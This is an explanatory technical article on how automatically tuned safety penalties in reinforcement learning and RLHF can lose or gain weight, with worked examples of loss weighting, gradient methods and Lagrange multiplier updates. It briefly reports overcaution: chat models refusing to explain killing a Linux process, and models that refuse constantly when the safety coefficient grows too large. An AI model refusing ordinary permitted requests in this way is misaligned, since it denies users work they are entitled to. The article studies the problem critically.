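# Automatically tuned safety penalties: how the safety term loses weight and what prevents it

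## What a safety coefficient does and what it means to tune it automatically

A safety coefficient is the number that multiplies a safety penalty in the objective on which developers train a machine-learning model. In the plainest case the model learns to maximize a single score:

reward − λ × cost

The reward measures how well the model does its task, and the cost measures how much unsafe behaviour it produces. The coefficient, λ (lambda), sets how many units of reward one unit of cost cancels. When λ is zero, safety doesn't affect what the model learns. In many training runs, a short program adjusts λ based on quantities it measures during training, so nobody sets it by hand. The question is whether such a program can reduce the weight of the safety term while the model is still unsafe, even though nobody decided that safety should count for less.

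In *Safe RLHF* (2023), Dai, Pan and colleagues built this arrangement for a language model. They trained one neural network on human judgements to score how helpful a response is (the reward model) and another to score how harmful it is (the cost model). Then they fine-tuned a chat model on the helpfulness score minus λ times the harmfulness score, while software adjusted λ. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats this set-up as the standard formulation and reuses scoring networks from the same project.

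### The constrained problem

The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that earned more. The system's policy at any moment is the rule that gives each available action a probability. A robot's actions are movements of its joints. For a language model, the whole response usually counts as one action, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), and the prompt is the situation in which the model acts.

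A constrained Markov decision process adds costs to this picture. It consists of states and actions, the probabilities with which one state leads to the next, a reward, and one or more costs, each with a limit. Safety Gym, a suite of simulated robot tasks on which much of the field tests its methods, is a concrete case. The robot earns reward for reaching a goal and incurs cost when it touches a hazard, and the hazards often lie on the way to the goal. The problem is then to

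maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where π is the policy, J_R its expected total reward, J_C its expected total cost, and d the limit, the highest cost the designer allows. "Expected" means an average over many episodes or prompts, so a policy can meet the limit and still behave badly on particular occasions.

Ordinary training algorithms maximize a single score and cannot handle a separate condition, so practitioners add the condition to the score and maximize J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d). If λ is fixed, λd is a constant that does not affect which policy is best, so the objective amounts to reward minus λ times cost. The limit d matters once λ can change, because software can then compare the cost with d to adjust λ.

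Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the application of these methods to language models. Developers first train a model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences between responses and fit a reward model to them, and finally use reinforcement learning to raise the scores that the reward model gives. A reward model is only an approximation of what people want, and a model that strays far from its starting point can find text that scores well and reads badly. Most RLHF systems therefore include a second kind of penalty, on the KL divergence between the model in training and a frozen earlier version, the reference model. For two probability distributions P and Q over responses y,

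KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y)/Q(y)]

The value is zero when P and Q agree and grows large when P puts much probability on responses that Q makes unlikely. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) multiplied this quantity by a coefficient β and subtracted the result from the reward, partly to keep the model in the range where the reward model's scores were valid. β sets the weight of the penalty, as λ does, but this penalty measures distance from an earlier model rather than harm.

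### A worked example

A small example shows how the coefficient determines the outcome. Suppose the policy is a single number x, with reward R(x) = 4x − x², cost C(x) = x and cost limit d = 1. Training with a given λ maximizes 4x − x² − λx. The maximum is at x = (4 − λ)/2, where the slope, 4 − 2x − λ, is zero.

| λ | best x | cost | reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
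| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The correct coefficient is λ = 2. It puts the cost exactly at the limit and gives a reward of 3, the highest possible within that limit. It also measures how much the limit restricts reward: near x = 1, a small increase in the limit raises the achievable reward by about twice as much. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, used the same slope, measured on simulated robots, to gauge how restrictive a limit is. The correct coefficient changes with the limit. At d = 1.5 it would be 1, and at d = 3 it would be 0, because the x with the highest reward overall, x = 2, is already within the limit.

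A correct coefficient exists in this example, which is not guaranteed when training neural networks. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, give an equally small problem where none exists: minimize cos x for x between 0 and π/2, while keeping sin x below some level between 0 and 1. Any fixed coefficient under 1 leads to x = π/2, which breaks the constraint. Any coefficient over 1 leads to x = 0, which over-satisfies the constraint and makes the objective much worse than necessary. No fixed coefficient gives the correct solution, which lies between these two points.

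### Why the choice goes to software

The first reason to tune a coefficient automatically is that finding a good value by hand takes many training runs. The coefficient sets how heavily the penalized quantity counts against the main objective, but nobody knows in advance what level of that quantity will result. Ramirez and colleagues describe a network that had to shed half its parameters, where a systematic search needed seven complete training runs to find a suitable coefficient. Kendall, Gal and Cipolla (2017), in *Multi-Task Learning Using Uncertainty to Weigh Losses for Scene Geometry and Semantics*, reported that a single trial often took many days. Spoor and colleagues mapped the trade-off on eight robot tasks, with 25 values of λ and ten random seeds for each. Together with their comparison runs, this came to 2,480 training runs and about 57,000 hours of processor-core time. The best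 value differed from task to task and from limit to limit, so the results for one task are of little use for the next.

A coarse sweep may also miss a working coefficient. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 on their language model. The values at both ends improved one objective at the expense of the other, and the moderate weights, 1 and 2, still did worse than the run in which λ changed during training, as judged by GPT-4. In a small classification task, Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 fixed coefficients across six orders of magnitude and none hit the required level, while an automatic rule hit it with 15 of 20 step sizes. They concede that a finer sweep might have found a working coefficient, but argue that the automatic rule is much less sensitive to its setting.

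Multiplying every reward by a constant leaves the best policy unchanged but multiplies the correct λ by that constant, as Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*. In the worked example, multiplying the reward by 10 raises the correct coefficient from 2 to 20. A developer who left it at 2 would get x = 1.9 and a cost of 1.9, almost as if there were no penalty. Stooke and colleagues add that the balance between reward and cost can shift considerably within one run, so a value that suits the start may not suit the end. Ziegler and colleagues also found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL values, which was their reason for letting β vary.

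Ramirez and colleagues also argue that stated limits improve accountability. Lowering a coefficient relaxes a safety requirement but "passes for hyperparameter tuning", whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change that others can contest. This is a good argument for limits but a weaker one for automation itself, because some automatic methods have no limit and, as Spoor and colleagues note, even the standard updates don't guarantee that their limit will be met. Hand-set weights remain common, both in fine-tuning large models (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, 2026) and in methods that steer a finished model while it generates text (*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, 2026).

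The automatic methods fall into three families. Learned loss weights make the coefficient a trainable parameter, which the optimizer adjusts along with the model's other parameters to lower the training loss. A Lagrange multiplier rises while the measured cost is above the limit and falls while it is below, though never below zero. An adaptive KL controller raises β when the model has moved further from the reference model than a chosen target and lowers β when it has moved less.

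### Drift toward the easy objective

Drift toward the easy objective means that the safety term's actual influence on training falls while the true cost is still above the limit. The easy objective is the task reward, which a model can increase more freely when the penalty weakens. If λ in the worked example falls from 2 to 1, the cost rises to 1.5, which is 50% above the limit, and the reward rises from 3 to 3.75. An engineer who watched only the reward would think training was going better.

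The definition depends on the penalty's influence and the true cost, which a training log may not contain. The log usually contains λ and a measured cost, and λ alone can mislead in either direction.

The safety coefficient λ should fall when the true cost is below the limit, because keeping it high would sacrifice reward for more safety than the designer asked for. Dai and colleagues report that by the third round of their training the model was safe enough, and the method tended to maintain its harmlessness rather than increase it. A plot of λ falling toward zero looks the same whether the run has this slack or has drifted. Telling the two apart requires the true cost, but the software has only the measured cost.

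λ can also stay high while the penalty loses its grip. Girgis and colleagues studied a popular training method that samples a group of responses to the same prompt and standardizes their scores, subtracting the group's average and dividing by its spread. If the code adds up reward and cost before this step, the weight that the standardized cost receives is λ multiplied by the spread of the costs and divided by the spread of the combined score. The less the costs differ within a group, the less they count. In the extreme case every response in the group violates the constraint equally, subtracting the average removes the cost altogether, and the violation leaves no trace in the update for that group, whatever λ is. If the true cost is over the limit, this is drift, although a plot of λ would show nothing wrong.

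Keeping λ very high doesn't solve the problem, because a coefficient can also be too large. At λ = 4 in the worked example, both the cost and the reward are zero. In a language model, the equivalent is refusing to answer, which is safe by the cost model's measure but useless to the person asking. Lambert recalls chat models from 2023 that would not explain how to "kill" a process on a Linux computer, a routine way of stopping a program, apparently because of the word. Lambert attributes such failures to the developers' data guidelines and deployment settings as well as to training, so they are not clear evidence that a coefficient was too high, but they do show how too much weight on harmlessness affects users.

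### The parts of the loop

Stooke and colleagues describe constrained training as a feedback control system. The limit is the setpoint, like the temperature set on a thermostat. The measured cost is like the thermometer reading, and λ is like the heater setting. When the model changes, the cost changes, so the software adjusts λ, which changes the model again.

The safety term can lose weight at each point of this loop. The update rule determines which way λ moves, and one that only minimizes training loss can shrink the penalty whether or not the model is safe. Even when the rule moves λ in the right direction, λ may fall too far before the effect shows up in the cost. If the measured cost is lower than the true cost, an unsafe model appears to have room below the limit. When the model is updated, scaling and normalization can change how strongly the penalty affects it. Finally, a ceiling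 on λ can keep it below the value needed to meet the limit, while a floor can stop it from falling further when the rest of the loop would lower it.

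## Loss weights learned by minimizing the training loss

The simplest way to tune a coefficient automatically is to treat it as another parameter of the model. Neural networks learn by gradient descent. At each step, software calculates how a small increase in each parameter would change the training loss, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A developer can make λ a parameter with one line of code, but gradient descent then shrinks λ to lower the loss, and the safety term disappears.

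### Why λ falls to zero

A loss is something to minimize, so the objective from the worked example changes sign and becomes

loss = −reward + λ × cost

The derivative of this loss with respect to λ is the cost. While the model still produces unsafe behaviour, the cost is positive, so gradient descent reduces the loss by lowering λ.

In the worked example, the cost equals x, and the best x for a given λ is (4 − λ)/2. Suppose λ starts at 3, the model reaches its best x after every change to λ, and each step subtracts 0.5 times the cost from λ.

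| Step | λ | cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 0.78 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 1.56 | 1.22 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 1.53 |
| 6 | 0.19 | 1.91 |
| 7 | 0 | 2.00 |

The cost passes the limit of 1 at step 4 and ends at 2, the same as with no penalty. The fall in λ also speeds up, because each cut raises the cost and the next cut is proportional to the cost. In the table, λ cannot go below zero. Without this floor, λ would turn negative at the last step and training would reward unsafe behaviour.

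Writing the cost limit d into the loss, as λ(cost − d), doesn't help. The derivative with respect to λ is then cost − d, so gradient descent lowers λ when the cost is above the limit and raises it when the cost is below. This is backwards; a Lagrange multiplier update uses the same quantity with the sign reversed. Making the weights on the task loss and the safety loss add up to one doesn't help either, because all the weight then moves to the smaller loss. The general problem, which Kendall and colleagues noted in 2017, is that weights learned by directly minimizing a weighted sum of losses quickly converge to zero.

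### Uncertainty weighting

Their remedy was to add a term that makes a low weight expensive. They were training one network to predict several things from the same image, with losses in different units, and they assumed that each task has its own noise level σ, the same for every input. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct answers is, apart from a constant,

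L/(2σ²) + log σ

where L is the task's squared error. The network learns σ along with its other parameters. A larger σ shrinks the first term, whose weight is 1/(2σ²), but increases the second. The two effects balance where the derivative with respect to σ is zero:

−L/σ³ + 1/σ = 0, so σ² = L and the weight is 1/(2L)

For classification losses, the formula differs by a factor of two but leads to the same weight. The weight can no longer collapse to zero while the loss is finite, but it is inversely proportional to the loss. A safety loss of 2.0 gets a weight of 0.25 and a task loss of 0.2 gets 2.5, so the objective on which the model already does well counts ten times as much per unit of loss.

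Putting σ² = L back into the formula gives ½ + ½ log L. The method therefore minimizes the sum of the logarithms of the losses, so halving one loss counts as much as halving any other. The purpose was to make the choice of units irrelevant, so that a depth error counts the same in metres as in centimetres. But a developer also can't give safety more priority by multiplying its loss by ten, because the learned weight drops to a tenth.

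A loss may be small because the task is easy, or because its labels are clean enough for the model to match closely. The survey *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020) counts it as an advantage that tasks with noisy labels automatically get less weight. This is reasonable for two equally important vision tasks. But if people disagree about which responses are harmful, the safety loss can't fall below a certain level however well the model learns, and uncertainty weighting gives safety less weight because of that disagreement.

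The formula also ignores the designer's limit on the safety loss, so a safety loss of 2.0 gets the weight 0.25 whether that limit is 3.0 or 0.5. The worked example shows the effect of this when one loss is the cost, x, and the other is (2 − x)², the amount by which the reward falls short of its maximum of 4. Uncertainty weighting then in effect applies a λ equal to the weight on the cost divided by the weight on the shortfall.

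| x (= cost) | reward shortfall | λ applied | λ that would hold x steady |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.5 | 3 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 1 |

At x = 1 the cost is at the limit, but the method applies only half the λ needed to keep x there. So x rises, which shrinks the shortfall and increases its weight, and this pushes x up further until it reaches 2. From x = 0.5, the same feedback pushes x down to zero, where there is no reward. The starting point that separates these two outcomes is x = 2/3, which is unrelated to the limit. Real losses rarely reach zero, so the weights tend to settle at finite values and the outcome is less extreme.

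Kendall and colleagues trained a network on reduced-size street photographs to classify every pixel, separate individual objects and estimate depth. With equal weights it scored 50.1% on pixel classes, less than a network trained on that task alone (59.4%). Fixed weights chosen by an approximate grid search reached 62.8%. Learned weights reached 63.4% and also did slightly better on the other two tasks. In the full-size model, the final weights for pixel classes, depth and object separation were in the ratio 43 : 1 : 0.16, though much of that spread may only reflect the different scales of the losses. They ended by asking whether the problem has a right answer without a single higher-level goal. In safety training, a cost limit would supply part of that goal.

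When σ is below 1, log σ is negative, so the total loss can fall below zero, as it does for the task loss of 0.2 above. Liebel and Körner (2018), in *Auxiliary Tasks in Multi-task Learning*, fixed this by replacing the logarithm with ln(1 + σ²), which is never negative. The change also weakens the preference for small losses but doesn't remove it. Repeating the derivation with their formula gives weights of about 0.31 and 1.35 for the losses of 2.0 and 0.2, a ratio of 4.4 instead of 10. In one of their tests, on images from a video game, a network that estimated the time of day was off by 83 minutes when it trained on that task alone and by 436 minutes when it also learned pixel classes and depth. The time-of-day task was included only to help the other tasks, so the larger error did little harm, but performance on a safety task could worsen in the same way.

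Kirchdorfer, Elich and colleagues found in *Analytical Uncertainty-Based Loss Weighting in Multi-Task Learning* (2024) that the learned σ can adapt slowly. From the usual starting values, the weights took about 100 epochs, a quarter of the run, to reach the course they followed from better starting values. Kendall and colleagues had reported convergence within a few hundred steps. The 2024 method computes the best σ directly from each batch of data instead of learning it, which makes the weight the inverse of the loss. It then passes the inverse losses through a softmax, a function that turns any set of numbers into positive weights adding up to one. A setting called the temperature controls how even the weights are. With losses of 2.0 and 0.2, the larger loss gets about 1% of the weight at a temperature of 1 and about 44% at a temperature of 20, and it never gets more than half at any temperature.

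*Parameter-Efficient Subspace Decoupling ViT for Mitigating Multi-Task Negative Transfer in Histological Scoring* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies uncertainty weighting to a network that grades liver tissue, but confines the learned variance to a fixed range and manually gives the rarer and more difficult tasks up to 20% more weight. This extra weight lasts if it multiplies both the loss and the log term. If it multiplies only the loss, the learned variance cancels it, unless the variance has reached a limit of its range.

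### GradNorm: equal rates of training

Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, found a case in which uncertainty weighting gave too little weight to the tasks that most needed training. Their network located five landmarks on photographs of faces and also classified gender, smiling, glasses and pose. At the higher of two image resolutions, uncertainty weighting shifted weight toward the landmarks, and the error on gender was 38.1%, compared with 18.6% for equal weights and 14.4% for GradNorm, the rival method that Chen and colleagues were promoting. At the lower resolution, uncertainty weighting did about as well as equal weights.

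GradNorm aims to make all tasks train at similar rates. It works with gradients: a loss's gradient is the list of its slopes with respect to the parameters, and the length of that list, its norm, measures how hard the loss pushes on the model. At each step, the software

1. divides each task's current loss by its loss at the start of training;
2. divides that ratio by the average ratio over all tasks, so that a task which has made less progress than the others gets a number above 1;
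3. raises the number to a power α, which the developer chooses, and multiplies it by the average gradient norm to get a target norm for the task;
4. adjusts the weights to bring each weighted gradient closer to its target.

To guard against the collapse described above, Chen and colleagues hold the targets constant when they compute the adjustment, because otherwise the weights drift toward zero. They also rescale the weights after every step to add up to the number of tasks.

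If the safety loss is still at 80% of its starting value and the task loss has fallen to 20%, GradNorm with α = 1 sets the target length of the safety gradient to four times that of the task gradient. This works better for a lagging safety objective than uncertainty weighting does. But GradNorm measures progress relative to each loss's starting value, not relative to a limit. Suppose the safety loss has fallen from 10 to 2 and the task loss only from 1 to 0.8. Because safety has made more progress, its gradient's target length is a quarter of the task gradient's. If the designer needs a safety loss of 0.5, the weighting has drifted toward the easy objective before the safety requirement is met.

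GradNorm can also give the safety term too much weight. In the face experiment, the classifiers for glasses and pose always settled on the most common answer and stopped improving. Chen and colleagues acknowledged that GradNorm would tend to keep raising the weights of such tasks. It would likewise keep raising the weight of a safety loss that had already reached its lowest achievable value, to the detriment of the task.

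### MGDA and PCGrad: compromises between gradients

Other methods start from gradient conflict, where a step that lowers one loss raises another. The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) chooses nonnegative weights that sum to one and make the combined gradient as short as possible. If that gradient isn't zero, a small step along it improves every objective. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a very small step improves every objective with nonzero weight by the same amount.

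Improving both objectives equally can require very unequal weights. If the safety gradient is ten times as long as the task gradient and at right angles to it, MGDA gives safety only about 1% of the weight. Li and colleagues criticize MGDA for favoring the shorter gradient, because an objective with a short gradient often has little room left to improve.

MGDA also stops as soon as no step improves every objective. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) points out that this happens wherever two gradients point in opposite directions. In the worked example, the gradients are opposed at every point between x = 0 and x = 2, because increasing x always improves the reward and decreasing it always improves the cost. A model that started at x = 1.5, with a cost 50% above the limit, would stay there, because reaching the limit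 would reduce the reward and MGDA never makes one objective worse to improve another.

*Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) presents PCGrad, which removes from each gradient the part that directly opposes the other and adds up what remains. For two convex losses, Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad ends either at the minimum of the plain sum of the losses or at a point where the gradients are exactly opposed. They consider exact opposition unlikely in practice, because training estimates gradients from small, noisy batches. A large network also has far more directions to move in than the one-number example. But reaching the minimum of the plain sum gives the same result as fixing λ at 1, which in the worked example is a cost of 1.5.

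Researchers who brought this technique to safe reinforcement learning added a cost limit. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) applies a PCGrad-style projection to the reward and safety gradients. *Enhancing Efficiency of Safe Reinforcement Learning via Sample Manipulation* (2024) combines the two gradients only while the cost is within a band around the limit. Above the band, the update reduces cost and ignores reward, so the limit provides the protection.

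### Comparisons with fixed weights

Most tests of these methods come from computer vision, and hardly any include a safety loss. On ordinary tasks, they give little reason to expect adaptive weights to outperform well-chosen fixed ones. Kurin and colleagues compared the plain sum of losses with MGDA, PCGrad and several other methods on three image datasets and on simulated robot tasks. When training included standard techniques to prevent overfitting and instability, none of the adaptive methods consistently beat the plain sum. They were also slower. On a set of 50 robot tasks, a run took about 15 hours with the plain sum and more than a week with MGDA or PCGrad.

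*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) trained models to translate English into two languages at once and varied the fixed loss weights to find the best available trade-offs between the languages. MGDA, PCGrad and GradNorm all reached trade-offs in this same set, and their weights barely changed in most runs. For French and Romanian, one of which had far less data, only unequal fixed weights of about 30% and 70% gave the best results, while the adaptive methods kept the weights nearly equal and did worse on new text.

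Safety depends on which point on the curve training reaches, because two equally efficient points may differ in whether they meet the cost limit. An adaptive method selects a point by its own criterion, such as equal progress, without using the designer's limit.

More recent tests also show that fixed weights can compete with adaptive ones, but the results depend heavily on which fixed weights are used. Kirchdorfer and colleagues trained networks on two street-scene tasks together and measured how far they fell short of networks trained on each task separately. With one type of network, the average shortfall was 1.9% for tuned fixed weights, 4.4% for their own method, 9.0% for uncertainty weighting and 59.9% for equal weights. With a second type, their method and uncertainty weighting did slightly better than tuned fixed weights. In *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* (2025), weights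 taken from an adaptive run and then held fixed gave competitive results, although some settings were unstable. The adaptive weights themselves settled to constants late in training. *AutoScale* (2025) describes the effort of finding good fixed weights as the main open problem.

Degrave and Korshunova (2021), in *Why are machine learning algorithms hard to tune?*, show that when the trade-off curve is concave, no search over fixed weights can find a compromise, because every fixed weight leads to one end of the curve or the other. The cosine example from Ramirez and colleagues is a case of this.

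Two studies made the same comparison in language models. In *MGDA-Decoupled*, Vári-Kakas, Park and Tagasovska (2026) fine-tuned two small models for helpfulness, instruction following, honesty and truthfulness. They explain their method, a variant of MGDA, using the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, but they didn't train on harmlessness. On the larger model, their variant beat equal weights by less than one percentage point on each objective, measured as wins minus losses against reference answers.

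Li and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B for both helpfulness and harmlessness. They used MGDA and their own variant of it, GAPO, which first rescales the gradients so that a short one no longer dominates. The table gives their results on one of two datasets.

| Training | Helpfulness score | Harmless responses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.33 | 69.2% |
| Helpfulness only | 9.52 | 38.9% |
| Harmlessness only | −7.21 | 99.5% |
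| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 79.6% |
| GAPO | 7.48 | 83.8% |

Both gradient methods improved helpfulness and harmlessness at once, as they were designed to. But about one in six of GAPO's responses was harmful, and the method has no limit on harm that would force further reduction. Safe RLHF, the method of Dai and colleagues, has a limit and a multiplier that responds to it, yet it did worse than MGDA on both measures and left the share of harmless responses about the same. Its average cost may already have met the limit, so that the multiplier didn't rise, or the multiplier may have been badly tuned, but the scores alone don't show which.

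## Lagrange multipliers: raising the penalty while the limit is exceeded

Treating a learned safety coefficient λ as a Lagrange multiplier prevents its collapse by reversing the sign of its update. The model still descends the loss −reward + λ(cost − d), where d is the cost limit, but λ ascends it, so λ rises while the cost is above the limit.

Platt and Barr (1987), in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, worked this out for neural networks. To make a network minimize a function f(x) while satisfying a condition g(x) = 0 exactly, they added λg(x) to f(x). Gradient descent on both variables fails because, at any x that breaks the condition, it can keep lowering the sum by pushing λ toward plus or minus infinity. The solution is a saddle point, where plain descent doesn't settle, so Platt and Barr reversed the sign of the update for λ. The network then behaves like a weight on a spring,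 with violations pulling it back toward the condition and the curvature of f + λg acting as friction. They proved that it comes to rest with the condition satisfied when f is a quadratic bowl and g is linear, as in the worked example. On a harder task, decoding a noisy signal, the network oscillated until they added a second penalty.

### The saddle-point problem and dual ascent

With a limit in place of an exact condition, the problem becomes

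minimize over x, maximize over λ ≥ 0: −R(x) + λ(C(x) − d)

This has the same solution as the original constrained problem. If x exceeds the limit, raising λ increases the loss without bound, so no such x can be the minimum. If x meets the limit, the second term is zero or negative, so the maximizing λ makes it zero and leaves only −R(x).

In training, software alternates between the two halves. It trains the model with the current λ, measures the cost and then applies the dual ascent rule:

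λ ← max(0, λ + η(cost − d))

The step size η sets how fast λ moves. The method is called dual ascent because it climbs the dual function, which is the lowest loss the model can reach at a given λ. In the worked example, with reward 4x − x², cost x and limit d = 1, the dual function is −(4 − λ)²/4 − λ. Reversing its sign gives an upper bound on the reward available within the limit. This bound is 4 at λ = 0, 3.25 at λ = 3 and 3 at λ = 2, where it equals the best achievable reward. The slope of the dual function is cost − d, so the software only needs to measure the cost to climb it.

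The table shows the results of running the rule with η = 0.5 from two starting points. The model reaches its best x after every change to λ.

| Step | λ, starting at 3 | cost | λ, starting at 0 | cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 2.75 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 1.75 |
| 2 | 2.56 | 0.72 | 0.88 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 2.42 | 0.79 | 1.16 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 2.32 | 0.84 | 1.37 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 0.88 | 1.53 | 1.24 |
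| 10 | 2.06 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 1.06 |

Both runs approach the correct coefficient, 2, and the distance to it shrinks by a quarter at each step. In the run from λ = 3, the first step lowers λ to 2.75, just as it did under gradient descent, where λ later collapsed. An engineer could not tell from the first few values of λ which rule the code uses. After the first step, dual ascent takes smaller and smaller steps down as the gap below the limit closes, whereas the steps under gradient descent kept growing.

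In the run from zero, the cost is above the limit at every step. Stopping after step 5 would leave a model 24% over the limit, with λ still rising. Each step adds η times the excess cost to λ, so λ is a running total of past excess, scaled by η. To get from 0 to 2 with η = 0.5, the excesses must add up to 4. A larger step size reduces this total but can make λ overshoot. Ramirez and colleagues note that multipliers typically start at zero, so this period of excess is normal in practice. Starting λ higher shortens it but sacrifices some reward early in the run.

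### Complementary slackness

At the solution, the multiplier and the cost satisfy

λ × (cost − d) = 0

Mathematicians call this complementary slackness. Either the cost is exactly at the limit or the multiplier is zero, and the multiplier can be zero only if the model meets the limit without any penalty. The worked example needs no penalty when the limit is 3, so dual ascent starting from λ = 3 lowers λ to 1.75, 0.81, 0.11 and then 0, where it stays.

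Dual ascent keeps raising λ while the cost is above the limit, so λ can't settle at zero or any other value until the cost comes down to the limit. Uncertainty weighting, GradNorm and MGDA have no such safeguard. But the update uses the measured cost, so the protection is only as good as the measurement. It also restricts only where λ can settle, not the values λ takes before then.

### What the proofs assume

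The theory assumes that at least one policy has a cost strictly below the limit (Slater's condition). This assumption keeps the correct multiplier finite. In the worked example, x = 0.5 leaves a margin of 0.5 below the limit and earns a reward of 1.75, which is 1.25 less than the best reward within the limit. The correct λ therefore can't exceed 1.25/0.5 = 2.5. If even the safest policy barely meets the limit, the margin is tiny and the multiplier may have to be very large.

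The next requirement is a zero duality gap, which means that the best bound from the dual function equals the best result achievable within the limit. Both are 3 in the worked example, but they differ in the cosine problem of Ramirez and colleagues. When sin x can be at most 0.6, the lowest cosine any single x can reach is 0.8, while the best bound from the dual function is 0.4.

A policy that chooses at random can close this gap. If it picks x = π/2 with probability 0.6 and x = 0 otherwise, the average sine is 0.6 and the average cosine is 0.4, which matches the bound. The average sine meets the limit, but 60% of the time the sine is 1, well above it.

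Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*, proved that the gap is also zero in reinforcement learning generally, if rewards and costs are bounded and Slater's condition holds. For any two policies, there is a third whose expected reward and costs are a weighted average of theirs, so the curve of best trade-offs has no dents. This result is for completely general policies. For a neural network, the gap is at most proportional to the network's error in approximating an arbitrary policy, and the bound gets looser with a larger multiplier or a longer planning horizon. Paternain and colleagues concede that networks usually output only the mean of a distribution, and sometimes its variance, so they can't represent every policy. This limitation matters most for robots. A language model gives a separate probability to every possible next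 piece of text, so it is closer to the general case.

A test of the theory used a small grid where an agent had to cross one of two bridges to reach a goal and stay off the unsafe one with 99% probability. When software found the exact best policy after every multiplier update, the duality gap effectively vanished. With only one policy update per multiplier update, the gap shrank more slowly, but the agent still learned to use the safe bridge. When the policy had to treat large blocks of the grid as single locations, the agent failed to learn the task.

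Retraining a large model to its optimum after every change in λ would take far too much computation, so in practice software updates the model and λ together. The standard justification requires λ to change much more slowly than the model. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, analysed such a method using the mathematics of coupled, noisy updates that run at different speeds. Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, extended this approach to neural-network policies and more general constraints. In their proof, the step sizes of both updates shrink toward zero, and λ's shrinks faster. Eventually the policy changes as if λ were constant, λ changes as if the policy had already adapted to it, and the pair converges to a fixed point.

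That fixed point is sure to meet the limit only if every local minimum of the cost does. This is plausible for a robot with a limit on motor force, if small changes can always lead it to a policy of using no force. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that if a policy can get stuck above the limit, the method may converge there, and the constraint is then just another penalty. Their robot experiments also departed from the proof, because the multiplier's step size started 600 times smaller than the policy's but shrank by no more than about 0.1% during a run.

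A 2020 blog post, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, argues against updating the multiplier more slowly than the policy. In its example, the policy chooses between two actions and must take the less rewarding one at least half the time. The best policy never takes that action when λ is below 1 and always takes it when λ is above 1. In a simulation with a slow multiplier, λ converged to the right value, but the policy kept switching between these two extremes. When the multiplier updated faster than the policy, the policy converged to taking the less rewarding action half the time, though slowly and with oscillations. The post's author had seen no complete analysis of this fast-multiplier version. The worked example avoids the switching because its best x changes smoothly with λ.

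### Limits that no policy can meet

If no policy can meet the limit, λ rises without end. Suppose the limit in the worked example is 0.5 but the model can't bring x below 0.6, perhaps because the cost model scores some harmless responses as slightly harmful. Once x has reached 0.6, every step adds 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 to λ. After a thousand more steps, λ is above 50 and x is still 0.6. Platt and Barr gave the extreme case of two contradictory conditions, x = 0 and x = 1. Their network settles at a compromise value while the multipliers go to infinity.

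As λ keeps rising, the task reward loses influence, which is the reverse of drift toward the easy objective. Training will then give up almost any amount of reward for a tiny reduction in cost. A language model would probably refuse constantly and still exceed the limit. If λ keeps climbing while the cost stays flat, the limit may be impossible to meet, and a developer using a fixed coefficient would not get this warning. Platt and Barr pointed out that a developer can cap the multipliers at some large value, but a λ that has reached its cap can no longer respond to further excess.

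### Solved dual problems without a safe policy

Even when the limit is reachable and the duality gap is zero, knowing the correct multiplier may not be enough to find a good policy. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) demonstrate this with a patrol task in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. An agent moves between a base and two regions. From the base it must go to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The best policy chooses between the two available moves with equal probability, so the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

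No fixed pair of weights produces this policy in training. Being at the base earns a reward of 1, and being in a region earns that region's multiplier.

| Multipliers | Best policy for those multipliers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| both below 1 | return to the base whenever possible | half the time at the base, so at least one region gets too little |
| one above 1 and larger than the other | stay in that region forever | the other region gets nothing |
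| both exactly 1 | every policy is equally good | no information about which to choose |

The last row gives the correct pair of multipliers. They allow every policy, including the best one. The 2020 blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays each move a third of the time, every strategy has the same expected winnings, but only the uniform strategy leaves the opponent nothing to exploit.

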